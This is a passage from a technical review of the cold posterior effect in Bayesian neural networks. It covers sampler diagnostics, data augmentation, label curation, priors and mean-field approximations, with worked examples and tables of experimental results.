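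The thesis also gives an exact condition for T = 1 to be locally optimal. Updating the posterior with one more observation from the true source must leave the average fit to the original training data unchanged, when averaged over what that observation might be. If the update improves this fit, a slightly colder posterior would predict better, and if it worsens the fit, a slightly warmer one would.

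The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is close to a definition. Lowering the temperature reduces the training loss for every model, even a perfectly specified one, so only the held-out loss is informative. The argument describes a cold posterior effect but does not show whether the noise scale, the prior or something else causes it.

In experiments with Bayesian linear regression, where the posterior is exact, assuming more noise than the data contained produced underfitting and a cold posterior effect with 5 observations. The effect was much smaller with 50. Assuming too little noise produced overfitting, and a warm posterior predicted better. A wrong likelihood can therefore make the best temperature lower or higher than 1.

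Zhang and co-workers also sampled convolutional networks on MNIST with Langevin dynamics, taking 10 samples for each of three random seeds. A very narrow prior, with a scale of 0.0005 instead of the usual 1, gave a high training loss and a strong cold posterior effect. The usual prior reduced the effect considerably, and so did a larger network. A prior this narrow would make almost any network underfit, so the comparison confirms the mechanism but is weak evidence about ordinary settings.

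Wenzel and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger effects in larger networks. They cooled the whole posterior, and the training-loss result does not carry over. If P(w) is the negative log prior, the derivative becomes

d(average L)/dβ = −(variance of L) − (covariance of L and P)

When the weights that fit best are also the largest, the covariance is negative, and cooling can raise the training loss. Zhang attributes the conflicting trends to this difference. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of cooling on the same networks.

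A mean-field approximation can revert towards the prior even when the exact posterior does not. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven methods on the same tasks and found a strong cold posterior effect for mean-field methods but a weak one for ensembles of interacting networks. A high training loss from one approximation is therefore poor evidence that the exact posterior underfits.

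Underfitting at T = 1 also occurs outside neural networks. Farris (2026), in *Using Statistical Mechanics to Improve Real-World Bayesian Inference*, fitted an eight-parameter model of platinum to measurements of its physical properties. The sampled curves visibly missed the thermal expansion data at T = 1 and followed them much better at T = 0.24, though these were the same data used in the fit. Farris chose T = 0.24 because the Fisher information peaks there, but for a quadratic energy in d parameters the Fisher information is d/(2T²), which keeps growing as T falls. The criterion therefore tends to favour cold temperatures whether or not they predict better.

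### Good generalisation at intermediate temperatures

Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) found both failures in one network by scanning finely over temperature in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*. They built a Langevin sampler that measures the minibatch noise in each gradient component and counts it towards the random noise the sampler needs. On a small network, its averages agreed with those of HMC to within about 2%. They then ran it on a network with about a million weights, using five million training examples.

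The task had ten classes, each with a reference list of 100 entries that were +1 or −1. Each example was a copy of its class's list in which each entry was flipped with probability 0.355. About 10% of the examples ended up closer to another class's list than to their own, so even an ideal classifier misclassifies about that many.

Their temperature divides the mean loss rather than the summed loss, so their values look tiny. Multiplying them by the number of examples, 5.03 million, converts them to the scale used here.

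| Their T | T on the summed energy | What the sampled networks did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 1.4% training error, 17% test error |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | The training loss jumps at about this temperature |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 5 | Lowest test error, about 11.3% |
| Much higher | Much higher | The networks fail to learn the training data |

The intermediate range thus runs from the ordinary posterior (T = 1) to a mildly warm one. There is no cold posterior effect here, as Bayesian theory predicts when the likelihood is right. Because the flips are independent, the exact class probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of the input, which the network can represent. Below T = 1, the network probably memorises the ambiguous tenth of the examples.

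The jump in the loss also departs from the quadratic rule, which predicts that the loss rises linearly with T. With a million weights and five million examples, the predicted rise is 0.1 nats per unit of T.

Training with Adam reached 11.2% error at its best stopping point and overfitted after that, while the sampler at T = 1.5 stayed near its best error for as long as it ran. Zambon and colleagues say this removes the need for a validation set, though the temperature still has to be found. They propose using the variance of the minibatch gradients to find it, since that variance was lowest in the same temperature range as the test error.

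On Fashion-MNIST (60,000 clothing images for training and validation, 10,000 for testing), the test error was about 20% for all temperatures equivalent to roughly T = 0.003 to 0.03. The highest temperature they report trying on this dataset is equivalent to about T = 0.06, so the experiment does not show whether T = 1 would have done worse. They also compressed each image to 100 binary values, which may explain much of the error. In both tasks they averaged the errors of individual networks rather than their predictions, which makes high temperatures look worse than they would for a Bayesian prediction.

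A follow-up on protein sequences found a similar optimum. Ghiringhelli, Zambon and Tiana (2026), in *Sampling weights at intermediate temperatures is optimal*, trained small transformers and a feedforward network on 1,000 synthetic sequences to fill in hidden amino acids. The test error was lowest at 1.1 to 1.3 times the temperature at which the training loss rose fastest. Early stopping gave test errors 0.01 to 0.04 higher. As the temperature increased, the loss jumped sharply in the feedforward network but rose smoothly in the transformers, leaving a wider range of good temperatures.

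### Telling the two failures apart

The same few measurements show whether a target is too narrow or too wide. The coverage figures below assume that the mean is correct and the predicted standard deviation is off by a factor of two.

| Measurement | Noise scale or temperature too small | Noise scale or temperature too large |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss of single samples | Close to the best fit | Well above the best fit |
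| Held-out loss | Much higher than training loss | High, and close to training loss |
| Mixing | Slow, chains may disagree | Fast, chains agree |
| Held-out values inside 95% intervals | 67% | 99.99% |
| Held-out values inside 50% intervals | 26% | 82% |
| Classifier's confidence | Above its accuracy | Below its accuracy |

Excess width is easier to detect with 50% intervals than with 95% intervals. A 95% interval that contains 99.99% of the values may look only slightly too wide, but a 50% interval that contains 82% of them is clearly too wide.

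Mixing is the weakest evidence in the table, because slow mixing also occurs when σ is small and correct, and fast mixing is normally desirable. Coverage can also mislead, because overconfidence about the function and an oversized σ in the predictions partly cancel. It helps to check coverage separately in regions with dense data, where σ dominates the predicted spread, and in regions with sparse data, where the spread of the sampled functions matters more.

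If the samples underfit, the next step is to check the posterior mode, which ordinary training with weight decay σ²/s² can find. If the mode also fits badly, the ratio σ²/s² is probably too large, and lowering the temperature of the whole posterior will not help because it does not move the mode. If the mode fits well, the posterior is too wide around it, and lowering the temperature or reducing σ and s together will narrow it.

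A Langevin sampler with too large a step can produce the same symptoms even when σ and T are correct, because the step inflates the sampled variance, as described in the first section. In a direction where the step size times the curvature is 1, the sampled variance is double the true variance. That direction behaves as if T were 2 and adds one nat to the summed energy instead of half a nat. Halving the step reduces the variance to 1.33 times its true value. If halving the step noticeably lowers the training loss of the samples, the step size needs fixing before anyone changes σ or T.

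## Why cooling helps in some experiments

If the model is right and the inference is accurate, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. When a colder posterior predicts better, either the sampler is inaccurate, or the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Researchers have argued about which since 2020, mostly based on experiments with image classifiers.

### The original experiment

Wenzel and colleagues found the effect in two classifiers. The first was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, which they trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested on the other 10,000. The second combined a convolutional layer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in order, and classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 20,000 reviews and tested it on 25,000. In both, each weight had a N(0, 1) prior, and the temperature applied to the whole posterior.

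The sampler was Langevin dynamics with momentum. It ran in cycles, each starting with a large step size that shrank to zero, and kept one network at the end of each cycle, when the discretisation error was smallest. For the image classifier, it made 1,500 passes through the training data and kept 27 networks. For the text classifier, it made 500 passes and kept 7.

At T = 1, the averaged prediction of the 27 image classifiers reached 88.2% accuracy and an NLL of 0.358. A single network of the same design, trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reached 92.2% accuracy. Cooling below T = 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and NLL. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged prediction was better than at T = 1 and better than the single network's. The text classifier reached 82.0% accuracy and an NLL of 0.425 at T = 1, and it did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Cooling also reduced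 the calibration error of both the image and text classifiers.

### Checking the sampler

A sampler that runs too hot would produce the same pattern, so Wenzel and colleagues measured their sampler's temperature. One measurement uses the momenta, whose exact distribution at temperature T is known. For each group of weights, they checked whether the average squared momentum fell inside the range that should contain it 99% of the time. It did in 98.9% of cases for the image classifier and 95.4% for the text classifier.

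The other measurement uses the weights. For a weight w with energy aw²/2, the weight times its energy gradient is aw², which averages to T in a correct simulation. At T = 1, the average was 0.94 for the image classifier and 0.99 for the text classifier. Without the shrinking steps and per-layer rescaling of the momentum, the image classifier's average was 1.7.

These tests detect whether a sampler is too hot or too cold in the region it explores, but not whether it has missed part of the posterior. If the chain stays around a minimum at w₀ and its displacement from that minimum is z, the measured quantity is a(w₀ + z)z. The w₀ term averages to zero and the rest still averages to T, so a trapped chain passes the tests.

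To check whether 27 networks were too few to average over, they fitted the NLL as a function of the number of networks and estimated 0.341 for an infinite ensemble at T = 1. This is only slightly better than 0.358 and still worse than the cooled ensembles. Changing the batch size between 32 and 256 images did not raise the best temperature to 1 either.

Their most direct check used synthetic data, for which T = 1 must be best on average. They drew a small network from a prior, gave it 100 random five-dimensional inputs, and sampled one of three labels for each input from the network's own probabilities. They then ran both their sampler, without minibatches, and HMC on networks with one to three layers of ten hidden units, and tested on 10,000 further points. Both samplers predicted best at T = 1 and agreed closely.

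This makes a gross error in the sampler unlikely, although these networks have at most a few hundred weights and the image classifier has hundreds of thousands. The N(0, 1) prior of the main experiments produced synthetic data sets in which every label was the same, so the test needed a prior scaled to the width of each layer instead. The guarantee that T = 1 is best covers data that the prior could plausibly have produced, so it may not extend to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

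### Full-batch HMC at T = 1

Izmailov and colleagues removed most of the doubt about the sampler by running HMC on networks of realistic size. They used the same two architectures, but in the image classifier they replaced batch normalisation with a layer that treats each image separately, because batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also gave the classifier a smoother activation function. They turned off data augmentation because random crops and flips would make the energy random.

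Each HMC trajectory for the image classifier took 70,248 steps, and every step required a gradient over all 40,960 training images. Three chains of 290 trajectories took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for the SGD baseline. One sample took about an hour on 512 TPU chips. The chains agreed well on predictions, with R̂ below 1.1 for 91% of the test probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but some individual weights had clearly not mixed.

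Without data augmentation, HMC at T = 1 reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks, 86.5% for mean-field variational inference and 83.4% for a single SGD network. HMC also had the best NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. So the posterior of a network this size can predict very well without cooling.

They varied the temperature under HMC only for the text classifier, from 0.03 to 10, with one chain of 40 samples at each value. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL. They also ran Wenzel and colleagues' own code on the text classifier with its default settings. At T = 1 it gave 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35, considerably better than the published scores, so the settings of the original run may explain part of the published text result.

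For the image classifier, the evidence on temperature comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler with each combination of normalisation and augmentation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | NLL at T = 1 | NLL at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
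| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling to a temperature of 0.1 cuts the NLL by about a quarter with data augmentation but raises it by about a fifth without. The type of normalisation doesn't change the direction of either effect.

Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, with less clear results. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, they measured 87.1% accuracy at T = 1 and 87.8% at T = 0.019, with almost identical NLLs of 0.392 and 0.393. They called this slightly inconclusive and looked for other explanations, partly because their text classifier used no augmentation and still seemed to need cooling. The two groups' T = 1 accuracies for nominally similar networks differ by nearly three points, more than the 0.7-point gain from cooling, so small differences between temperatures in such runs are weak evidence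 of a real effect.

Turning off augmentation removes the effect but does not give the best classifier. The highest accuracy in the table, 91.1%, comes from combining augmentation with cooling, compared with 89.6% for HMC without augmentation. Someone who wants good predictions will therefore keep the augmentation and have to choose a temperature.

Cooling also helped HMC when the test images differed from the training images. On CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC's accuracy at T = 1 fell to 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the 50-network ensemble and 78.8% for Langevin sampling. On a small MNIST network with strong noise added to the test images, single HMC samples at T = 1 were right about 20% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for SGD. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 closed this gap. Each sample at T = 1 has a higher training loss than a trained network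 (see the previous section). Averaging over samples makes up for this on clean images, but much less well on corrupted ones. The best temperature therefore depends on the test data, even with the same sampler and training data.

### Too much label noise in the softmax

A softmax classifier has no noise parameter σ, so the prior on its weights determines the implied amount of label noise. Adlam and colleagues argue that standard priors often imply far more label noise than MNIST or CIFAR-10 contain, and that cooling corrects this indirectly.

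Their experiment replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process that used the kernel of an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They passed its outputs through a softmax and trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They sampled the outputs with elliptical slice sampling, which needs no gradients or step size, so minibatch noise or a poorly chosen step size cannot explain why accuracy and log-likelihood improved below T = 1.

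The amount of label noise the model implies depends on how large its outputs are under the prior. The 2% chance of disagreement in the two-class example above assumes a prior variance of 1,000. With a variance of 1, the chance is 36%. Such a model remains uncertain about an image's label even after that label is observed, whereas a person who learns that an MNIST digit is a 7 has practically no doubt left.

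This explanation fits the Gaussian process better than it fits ResNet-20. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their N(0, 1) prior and showed them the training images, a typical network gave nearly all its probability to the same one or two classes for every image. Such a network expects very little label noise, and its fault is instead that it is confidently wrong. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that individual HMC samples were often overconfident, sometimes giving the right class a probability near 0, while their average was well calibrated.

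*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* tests the idea by adding the missing noise setting to the classifier. In its noisy Dirichlet model, an observed label makes one class probability likely to be high, and a parameter α controls how high. Leaving aside the network's prior, a label gives its class the same expected probability as tempering the softmax likelihood at T = α does under a uniform prior over class probabilities, the case worked out in an earlier section. In the paper's image experiments, this model matched or beat tempered posteriors without using a temperature. This is good evidence that cooling can act as a noise setting, but it doesn't show that a plain softmax always needs one, since the unaugmented CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table above did worse when cooled.

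### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison traces the clean labels to how people build benchmarks. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out doubtful images, and the makers of ImageNet required several workers to agree on each label. In his model, S people label each image, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. This raises the likelihood to the power S, as explained earlier.

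Wenzel and colleagues had noticed that a softmax raised to a power could be a proper likelihood if the leftover probability went to an extra label. They rejected this as un-Bayesian because it gives probability to something that everyone knows cannot happen. But in Aitchison's model, the extra label stands for something that does happen: the labellers disagree on an image, and somebody throws it away.

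Aitchison tested the theory on synthetic data from a Gaussian process. With the right prior, T = 1 was best for ordinary regression and classification. When he filtered the data by agreement among S labellers, then trained and tested in the usual way, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S. The same happened with small neural networks over 500 synthetic data sets.

The most informative real data came from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers described the shape of each galaxy. Aitchison made one set of 12,500 random galaxies and another of the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, and used 2,500 from each for training. Cooling cut both the test error and the NLL by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set, but by only about 20% on the random set. He augmented both sets with random rotations, which may explain why cooling helped on the random set at all, but does not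 obviously explain why it helped much more on the high-agreement set.

He also used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. All the labellers agreed on almost half of the images. Cooling greatly improved a network trained on these images with one label each, but only slightly improved one trained on all the labels. Fifty labels that nearly all agree make the likelihood almost 50 times as strong, as tempering at T = 0.02 does. The result is therefore consistent with curation, but it would also appear if a stronger likelihood helped for any other reason.

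Finally, he replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the share of random labels grew, cooling helped less and eventually hurt. He argues that a bad prior would not produce this pattern, since the prior over weights is unrelated to label noise. But a very cold posterior fits wrong labels more closely whatever the prior is, so under most explanations one would expect cooling to hurt with enough label noise.

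Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, ran a harder test of whether curation alone explains why cooling helps. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are both curated, so if curation were enough, networks trained on them should need cooling with or without augmentation. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler on the full data sets without augmentation and found that T = 1 was close to the best of the six temperatures they tried between 0.001 and 1.

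They then curated data artificially by training a classifier on part of the data, drawing S labels for each remaining image from the classifier's predicted probabilities, and keeping only the images whose S labels all matched. Cooling helped when they filtered both the training and test sets this way, but not when they filtered only the training set.

This pattern agrees with the theory. In the earlier example, agreement among three labellers raised the probability of "cat" from 0.8 to 0.985, so a network that correctly predicts 0.8 for one labeller looks underconfident on a filtered test set. Colder posteriors tend to give sharper predictions, so they score better on that set. On an unfiltered test set, 0.8 is the correct probability, and sharper predictions don't improve the score. Curation can therefore produce a cold posterior effect, partly through the way we score predictions, but the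 curation of CIFAR-10 and SVHN seems too weak to produce the effect alone.

### What augmentation does to the likelihood

Data augmentation is the proposed cause with the clearest experimental support. Noci and colleagues confirmed that adding it produced a cold posterior effect on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. It is harder to explain why augmentation has this effect.

Cooling helps in some experiments partly because the usual training loss with augmentation is not the negative log of a probability that the model assigns to the label. Suppose a network gives the correct class 0.9 for a photograph and 0.5 for its mirror image. If we treat the orientation as unknown, the probability of the label is the average, 0.7, and its negative log is 0.357. Training on random versions instead averages the two negative logs, which gives 0.399. Wenzel and colleagues show that the average of the negative logs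 is never smaller than the negative log of the average. They treat the resulting distribution as an approximation to a proper posterior, and conclude that one should not change the data count to allow for augmentation.

Nabarro and colleagues (2021) tried to build augmentation into the model properly, with the correct average inside the likelihood, in *Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Cold Posterior Effect*. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the effect persisted, which suggests that mishandled augmentation is not its only cause.

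Bachmann and colleagues instead look at how many independent observations the augmented copies are worth. Their formula from an earlier section, (v + Bσ²)/(v + σ²), applies when the code adds up the log likelihoods of B copies. It is never below 1, so it calls for a warm posterior, whereas the experiments find a cold one. But the standard training loop, as explained earlier, counts each image only once in total, so there we have to divide the formula by B:

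best T = (v + Bσ²) / (B(v + σ²))

The best temperature is never above 1. With v = σ², it is 0.6 for five copies and approaches 0.5 as the number of copies grows. Averaging over noisy copies makes each observation less informative than the original. In this problem of estimating a mean, the copies contain nothing new, so cooling only recovers the information in the original samples. With images, the copies can also add information, which would lower the best temperature further.

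A network that already treats altered copies of an image alike learns almost nothing from the extra copies. Bachmann and colleagues tested an untrained ResNet-18 on 20 photographs of cats, each altered in 100 ways. The prediction errors for copies of one cat clustered tightly, while the errors for 2,000 different cats did not. The researchers then compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks built to be nearly unaffected by rotations or flips, and found that the more invariant networks needed less cooling. A general fault in the prior or the sampler would not obviously produce that ordering, so this is some of the better evidence for a specific mechanism.

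Counting augmented copies as extra data does not account for temperatures as low as 0.01 or 0.0001. The data count alone would justify T = 0.01 only if each image and its altered copies carried as much information as 100 independent images. Random crops of four pixels and mirror images can hardly add that much. Once T is low enough, the ensemble consists of well-trained networks and its score may change little with further cooling, so a good score at T = 0.0001 doesn't mean that the data should get 10,000 times their normal weight.

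### A poor prior

Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected that the prior was the reason cooling helped. A network drawn from their N(0, 1) prior assigns almost every image to the same few classes, so the prior favours implausible image classifiers. They tried scaling the prior variance to each layer's width, and also forcing the bias terms close to zero, but individual draws still gave the same answer for every image.

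Changing the overall width of the Gaussian prior did not help either. They tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature stayed well below 1. At 0.001 the network did badly at every temperature. They ran these tests with data augmentation, so a fault in the likelihood could have kept the best temperature low whatever the prior was. Izmailov and colleagues varied the width without augmentation, at T = 1, and found that a wide range worked well on CIFAR-10 and IMDB and that only very narrow priors hurt much.

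They also changed the prior's shape on IMDB. A Gaussian gave 86.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.311, a mixture of two Gaussians gave 86.3% and 0.317, and a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, gave 86.9% and 0.304. With only 80 samples from one chain each, these differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. They suggest that architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the distribution of each weight does.

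*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) reported more mixed results. As Noci and colleagues summarise it, heavy-tailed priors improved the predictions of fully connected networks and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks they also removed the effect but improved the predictions less. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights in a filter improved convolutional networks without reducing the effect. So a better prior does not always reduce the cold posterior effect, and a prior can remove the effect partly by making the cold posterior's predictions worse.

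Changing the amount of data also changes the prior's influence, since the prior matters more when n is small. If curation explains why cooling helps, the best temperature should not depend on n, because a random subset of curated images is just as curated. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation, and kept the number of gradient updates the same. Cooling helped more on smaller subsets, though it had shown no effect on the full set.

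The same trend appeared in a problem simple enough to plot. The data came from two round Gaussian clouds with unit variance, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the best boundary between them is a straight line. The network had one hidden layer and was sampled using full batches. With 32 points, the boundary at T = 1 was more complicated than the one at T = 0.01, and cooling helped more as the number of points fell.

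The two-cloud problem excludes several other explanations for why cooling helps. Nobody curated or augmented the data. The labels are noisy, because the clouds overlap and even the best boundary gets about 8% of points wrong. The network can represent that boundary, so the likelihood is not the problem either. The remaining explanation is a prior that gives too much weight to complicated functions. However, we know that the true boundary is simple in this problem. Data sets drawn from the network's own prior would usually have more complicated boundaries, and T = 1 would be best on average over many of them.

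The subset results do not fit every earlier observation. Wenzel and colleagues compared sampling at T = 1 with SGD on the same energy while reducing the amount of training data. For the image classifier, SGD's NLL became much worse with few images, while the T = 1 posterior degraded gently. For the text classifier, the posterior degraded more than SGD. They considered the results inconclusive, though somewhat suggestive of a problem with the prior. The comparison with SGD also does not show whether cooling helps, since a posterior at T = 1 and a single trained network can both be worse than a cooled ensemble.

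Aitchison found that cooling can help even when there is no posterior spread to reduce. He trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation by ordinary optimisation, raising the likelihood to the power 1/T and keeping the prior fixed. Lower temperatures helped a great deal. The optimiser returns a single network, so lowering the temperature only weakens weight decay relative to the likelihood. Aitchison interprets this as support for curation, since the likelihood deserved more weight. The result equally supports the view that the prior was too strong, because only the relative weight of the likelihood and prior affects the optimum.

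Some researchers have used this ambiguity to move the correction into the prior. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, designed a prior that favours networks with confident predictions on the training inputs. At T = 1 it nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior. The factor C(x, w) in Zhang's thesis has a similar effect in theory. The result shows that an ordinary Bayesian model can get most of the benefit of cooling if its prior is allowed to depend on the inputs, but it doesn't settle whether the original problem was in the prior.

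### Regression and Q-learning

Most of these explanations concern classification. In Gaussian-process regression, cooling helps when σ is too large and hurts when σ is right. If a missing noise setting is an important cause of the cold posterior effect, regression networks with a reasonable σ should rarely need cooling.

Results on the UCI data sets, small tables often used to test regression methods, agree with this. Fortuin and colleagues found that T = 1 worked best and that cooling made their chains less stable. On five of these data sets, each split at random 20 times, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC only at T = 1. Their network had 50 hidden units and output a mean and a standard deviation, so it estimated the noise for each input. HMC matched or beat the other methods on log-likelihood and squared error in nearly every case.

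These UCI problems differ from CIFAR-10 in several ways. The measurements contain noise, nobody removed the ambiguous ones, nobody augmented the data, and the networks are small. The absence of a cold posterior effect therefore fits the label-noise, curation and augmentation explanations equally well. It does count somewhat against the idea that Gaussian priors on weights are bad everywhere, because the UCI data sets have at most about 11,000 rows and the effect of a bad prior should be clearest with little data.

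Q-learning is also a regression problem, but cooling helped there. A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error, using a network that predicts the total future reward of each possible action. The training target for an action is the reward just received plus the network's own slightly discounted prediction of the best total the agent can achieve from the next state. In *Priors Matter* (2025), van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan sampled such networks with a Gaussian likelihood and found that the agents performed better at lower temperatures. Their statistical tests showed that the Gaussian assumption often failed.

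In temporal-difference learning, the target treated as an observation contains the network's own prediction, so its error changes during training and is related to the errors for neighbouring states. Rewards can also be rare and large, which produces a few huge residuals among many tiny ones. No single σ describes such errors well, and a σ large enough for the rare ones makes the model far too cautious about the rest. A lower temperature then compensates for a noise scale that is too large for most of the data, much as it does in the Gaussian process.

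The agent is also scored by the reward it collects, not by held-out NLL. Lowering the temperature narrows the posterior, which changes which actions the agent tries and therefore which data it sees next. A lower temperature could therefore increase the agent's reward by making it explore less, even if its predictions of future reward became worse calibrated.

Together with the UCI results, this suggests that the benefit of cooling depends more on how well the likelihood describes the targets than on whether the task is regression or classification. When the noise is ordinary measurement error and the network estimates its size, T = 1 works. When the targets are cleaner than the likelihood assumes, or the likelihood weakens the effect of each observation by averaging over altered copies, cooling partly compensates. The main exceptions are the experiments with small subsets and the two clouds,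 where cooling helped even though the likelihood was adequate. A prior that favours the wrong functions therefore has to be part of the explanation, at least when data are scarce.

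## How approximate inference changes the best temperature

A Bayesian model with the right prior and noise scale can still predict better at a temperature far below 1 if the inference method approximates its posterior. Mean-field variational inference makes predictions too uncertain on inputs like the training data, and a lower temperature narrows them. Samplers that use minibatches and large steps draw from a distribution warmer than their target. In both cases the best temperature depends partly on the inference method.

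### Mean-field variances in linear regression

In linear regression the exact posterior has a formula, so we can measure the error of an approximation directly. With P weights the posterior is Gaussian, and the inverse of its covariance is

A = XᵀX/σ² + I/s²

where X has one training input per row and I is the identity matrix. A is also the matrix of second derivatives of the energy.

Let the mean-field Gaussian have mean m and variance dⱼ for weight j. If μ is the exact posterior mean, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fitted Gaussian to the posterior is, up to a constant,

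½(m − μ)ᵀA(m − μ) + ½ Σⱼ (Aⱼⱼdⱼ − log dⱼ)

The first term vanishes at m = μ, so the fitted mean is exact. Setting the derivative with respect to dⱼ to zero gives

dⱼ = 1/Aⱼⱼ

Mean-field inference gives weight j the variance it would have if we knew all the other weights. The exact variance, (A⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, includes the uncertainty about the others, so it is at least as large. This is the usual reason for calling mean-field inference overconfident.

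Predictions behave differently. At an input x, the exact posterior gives the function a variance of xᵀA⁻¹x, and the mean-field Gaussian gives Σⱼ xⱼ²dⱼ. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. To see why, multiply A by the mean-field covariance and add up the diagonal. Each weight contributes Aⱼⱼ/Aⱼⱼ = 1, so the total is P, and the exact covariance also gives P. Substituting XᵀX = σ²(A − I/s²) into the sum over training inputs then leaves

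Σᵢ (mean-field variance − exact variance at xᵢ) = (σ²/s²) × Σⱼ (exact variance − mean-field variance of weight j)

The right side cannot be negative, so mean-field inference produces excess variance at the training inputs, equal to σ²/s² times the variance it loses in the weights.

The error in the width of the mean-field prediction depends on the direction of the input. Odgers and colleagues show that the prediction is too wide along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, unless it is exact there. For test inputs that are equally likely to point in any direction, it is too narrow on average. They also show that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly 1 over the axes of the exact posterior, so predictions that are slightly too narrow in many directions can balance ones that are far too wide in a few. A colder posterior is therefore better for inputs that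 resemble the training data, and a warmer one may be better for unfamiliar inputs. The likelihood and prior are correct here, and there is no data augmentation.

### An example with 2 and 1,024 weights

Suppose every training input has length 1 and points along the diagonal, so that all P coordinates equal 1/√P. Let the prior variance be 1 and let n/σ² = 100. The exact precision (the inverse of the variance) along the diagonal is 1 + 100, so the exact variance there is 1/101 = 0.0099, whatever P is. Each diagonal entry of A is 1 + 100/P, so the mean-field variance at a training input is

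1 / (1 + 100/P)

Cooling the whole posterior multiplies the mean-field variances by T, as an earlier section explained. The table shows the T at which the mean-field variance equals the exact variance, separately for inputs on the diagonal and for inputs of length 1 at right angles to it. The data carry no information about the inputs at right angles.

| Weights | Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Matching T |
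|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | On the diagonal | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.50 |
| 2 | At right angles | 1 | 0.0196 | 51 |
| 1,024 | On the diagonal | 0.0099 | 0.911 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | At right angles | 1 | 0.911 | 1.10 |

With 1,024 weights, the data add only about 0.1 to the precision of each weight, compared with 1 from the prior, so each weight stays close to its prior. But the data do determine the sum of the weights. The exact posterior represents this with negative correlations, so a higher value of one weight goes with lower values of the others. A Gaussian with independent weights cannot represent these correlations.

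The error also depends on how we parameterize the model. If we rotate the coordinates so that the diagonal becomes one of the axes, A becomes a diagonal matrix and the mean-field posterior is exact. The rotation leaves the functions, the prior over them and the data unchanged, but it moves the best temperature from 0.011 to 1.

The next table shows how much the error increases expected NLL with 1,024 weights, 25 observations and σ = 0.5. All predictions use σ² as the noise variance.

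| Prediction | NLL on the diagonal | NLL at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.745 | 1.53 |
| Mean-field, T = 1 | 1.105 | 1.53 |
| Mean-field, T = 0.011 | 0.745 | 2.65 |
| Posterior mean alone | 0.746 | 2.73 |

Cooling fixes the predictions on familiar inputs but makes those on unfamiliar inputs much worse. A test set of only familiar inputs will not reveal the harm. On such inputs, even dropping the epistemic uncertainty barely worsens the predictions, because its variance of 0.0099 is tiny compared with the noise variance of 0.25. Odgers and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations of a similar problem, where setting T too low did much less harm than leaving it at 1.

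The paper also states that the mean-field variance approaches the prior variance as P grows. This holds if the inputs keep a fixed norm, as they do here. But in the paper's own set-up the variance of each coordinate does not depend on P, so the norm of the inputs grows with P. By the formula above, each weight's variance then stays below the prior variance instead of approaching it.

Their other experiments gave similar results. They fitted a curve with 16 and then 1,024 fixed bump-shaped functions. The exact predictions barely differed, but the mean-field intervals were much too wide with 1,024. They used 500 such functions on UCI regression data and looked for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. It was below 1 for inputs like the training data and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar inputs. This held for all five measures of closeness they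 tried. They also trained two neural networks on a sine curve and got wider intervals from the one with 512 units per layer than from the one with 16. This result is only suggestive because they had no exact posterior to compare with.

### Why wide networks revert to the prior

Mean-field inference gets the mean right in linear regression, but in a neural network, where the weights of successive layers multiply each other, the mean can be wrong too. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that for certain networks the best mean-field predictions approach the prior's predictions as the width grows, whatever the data.

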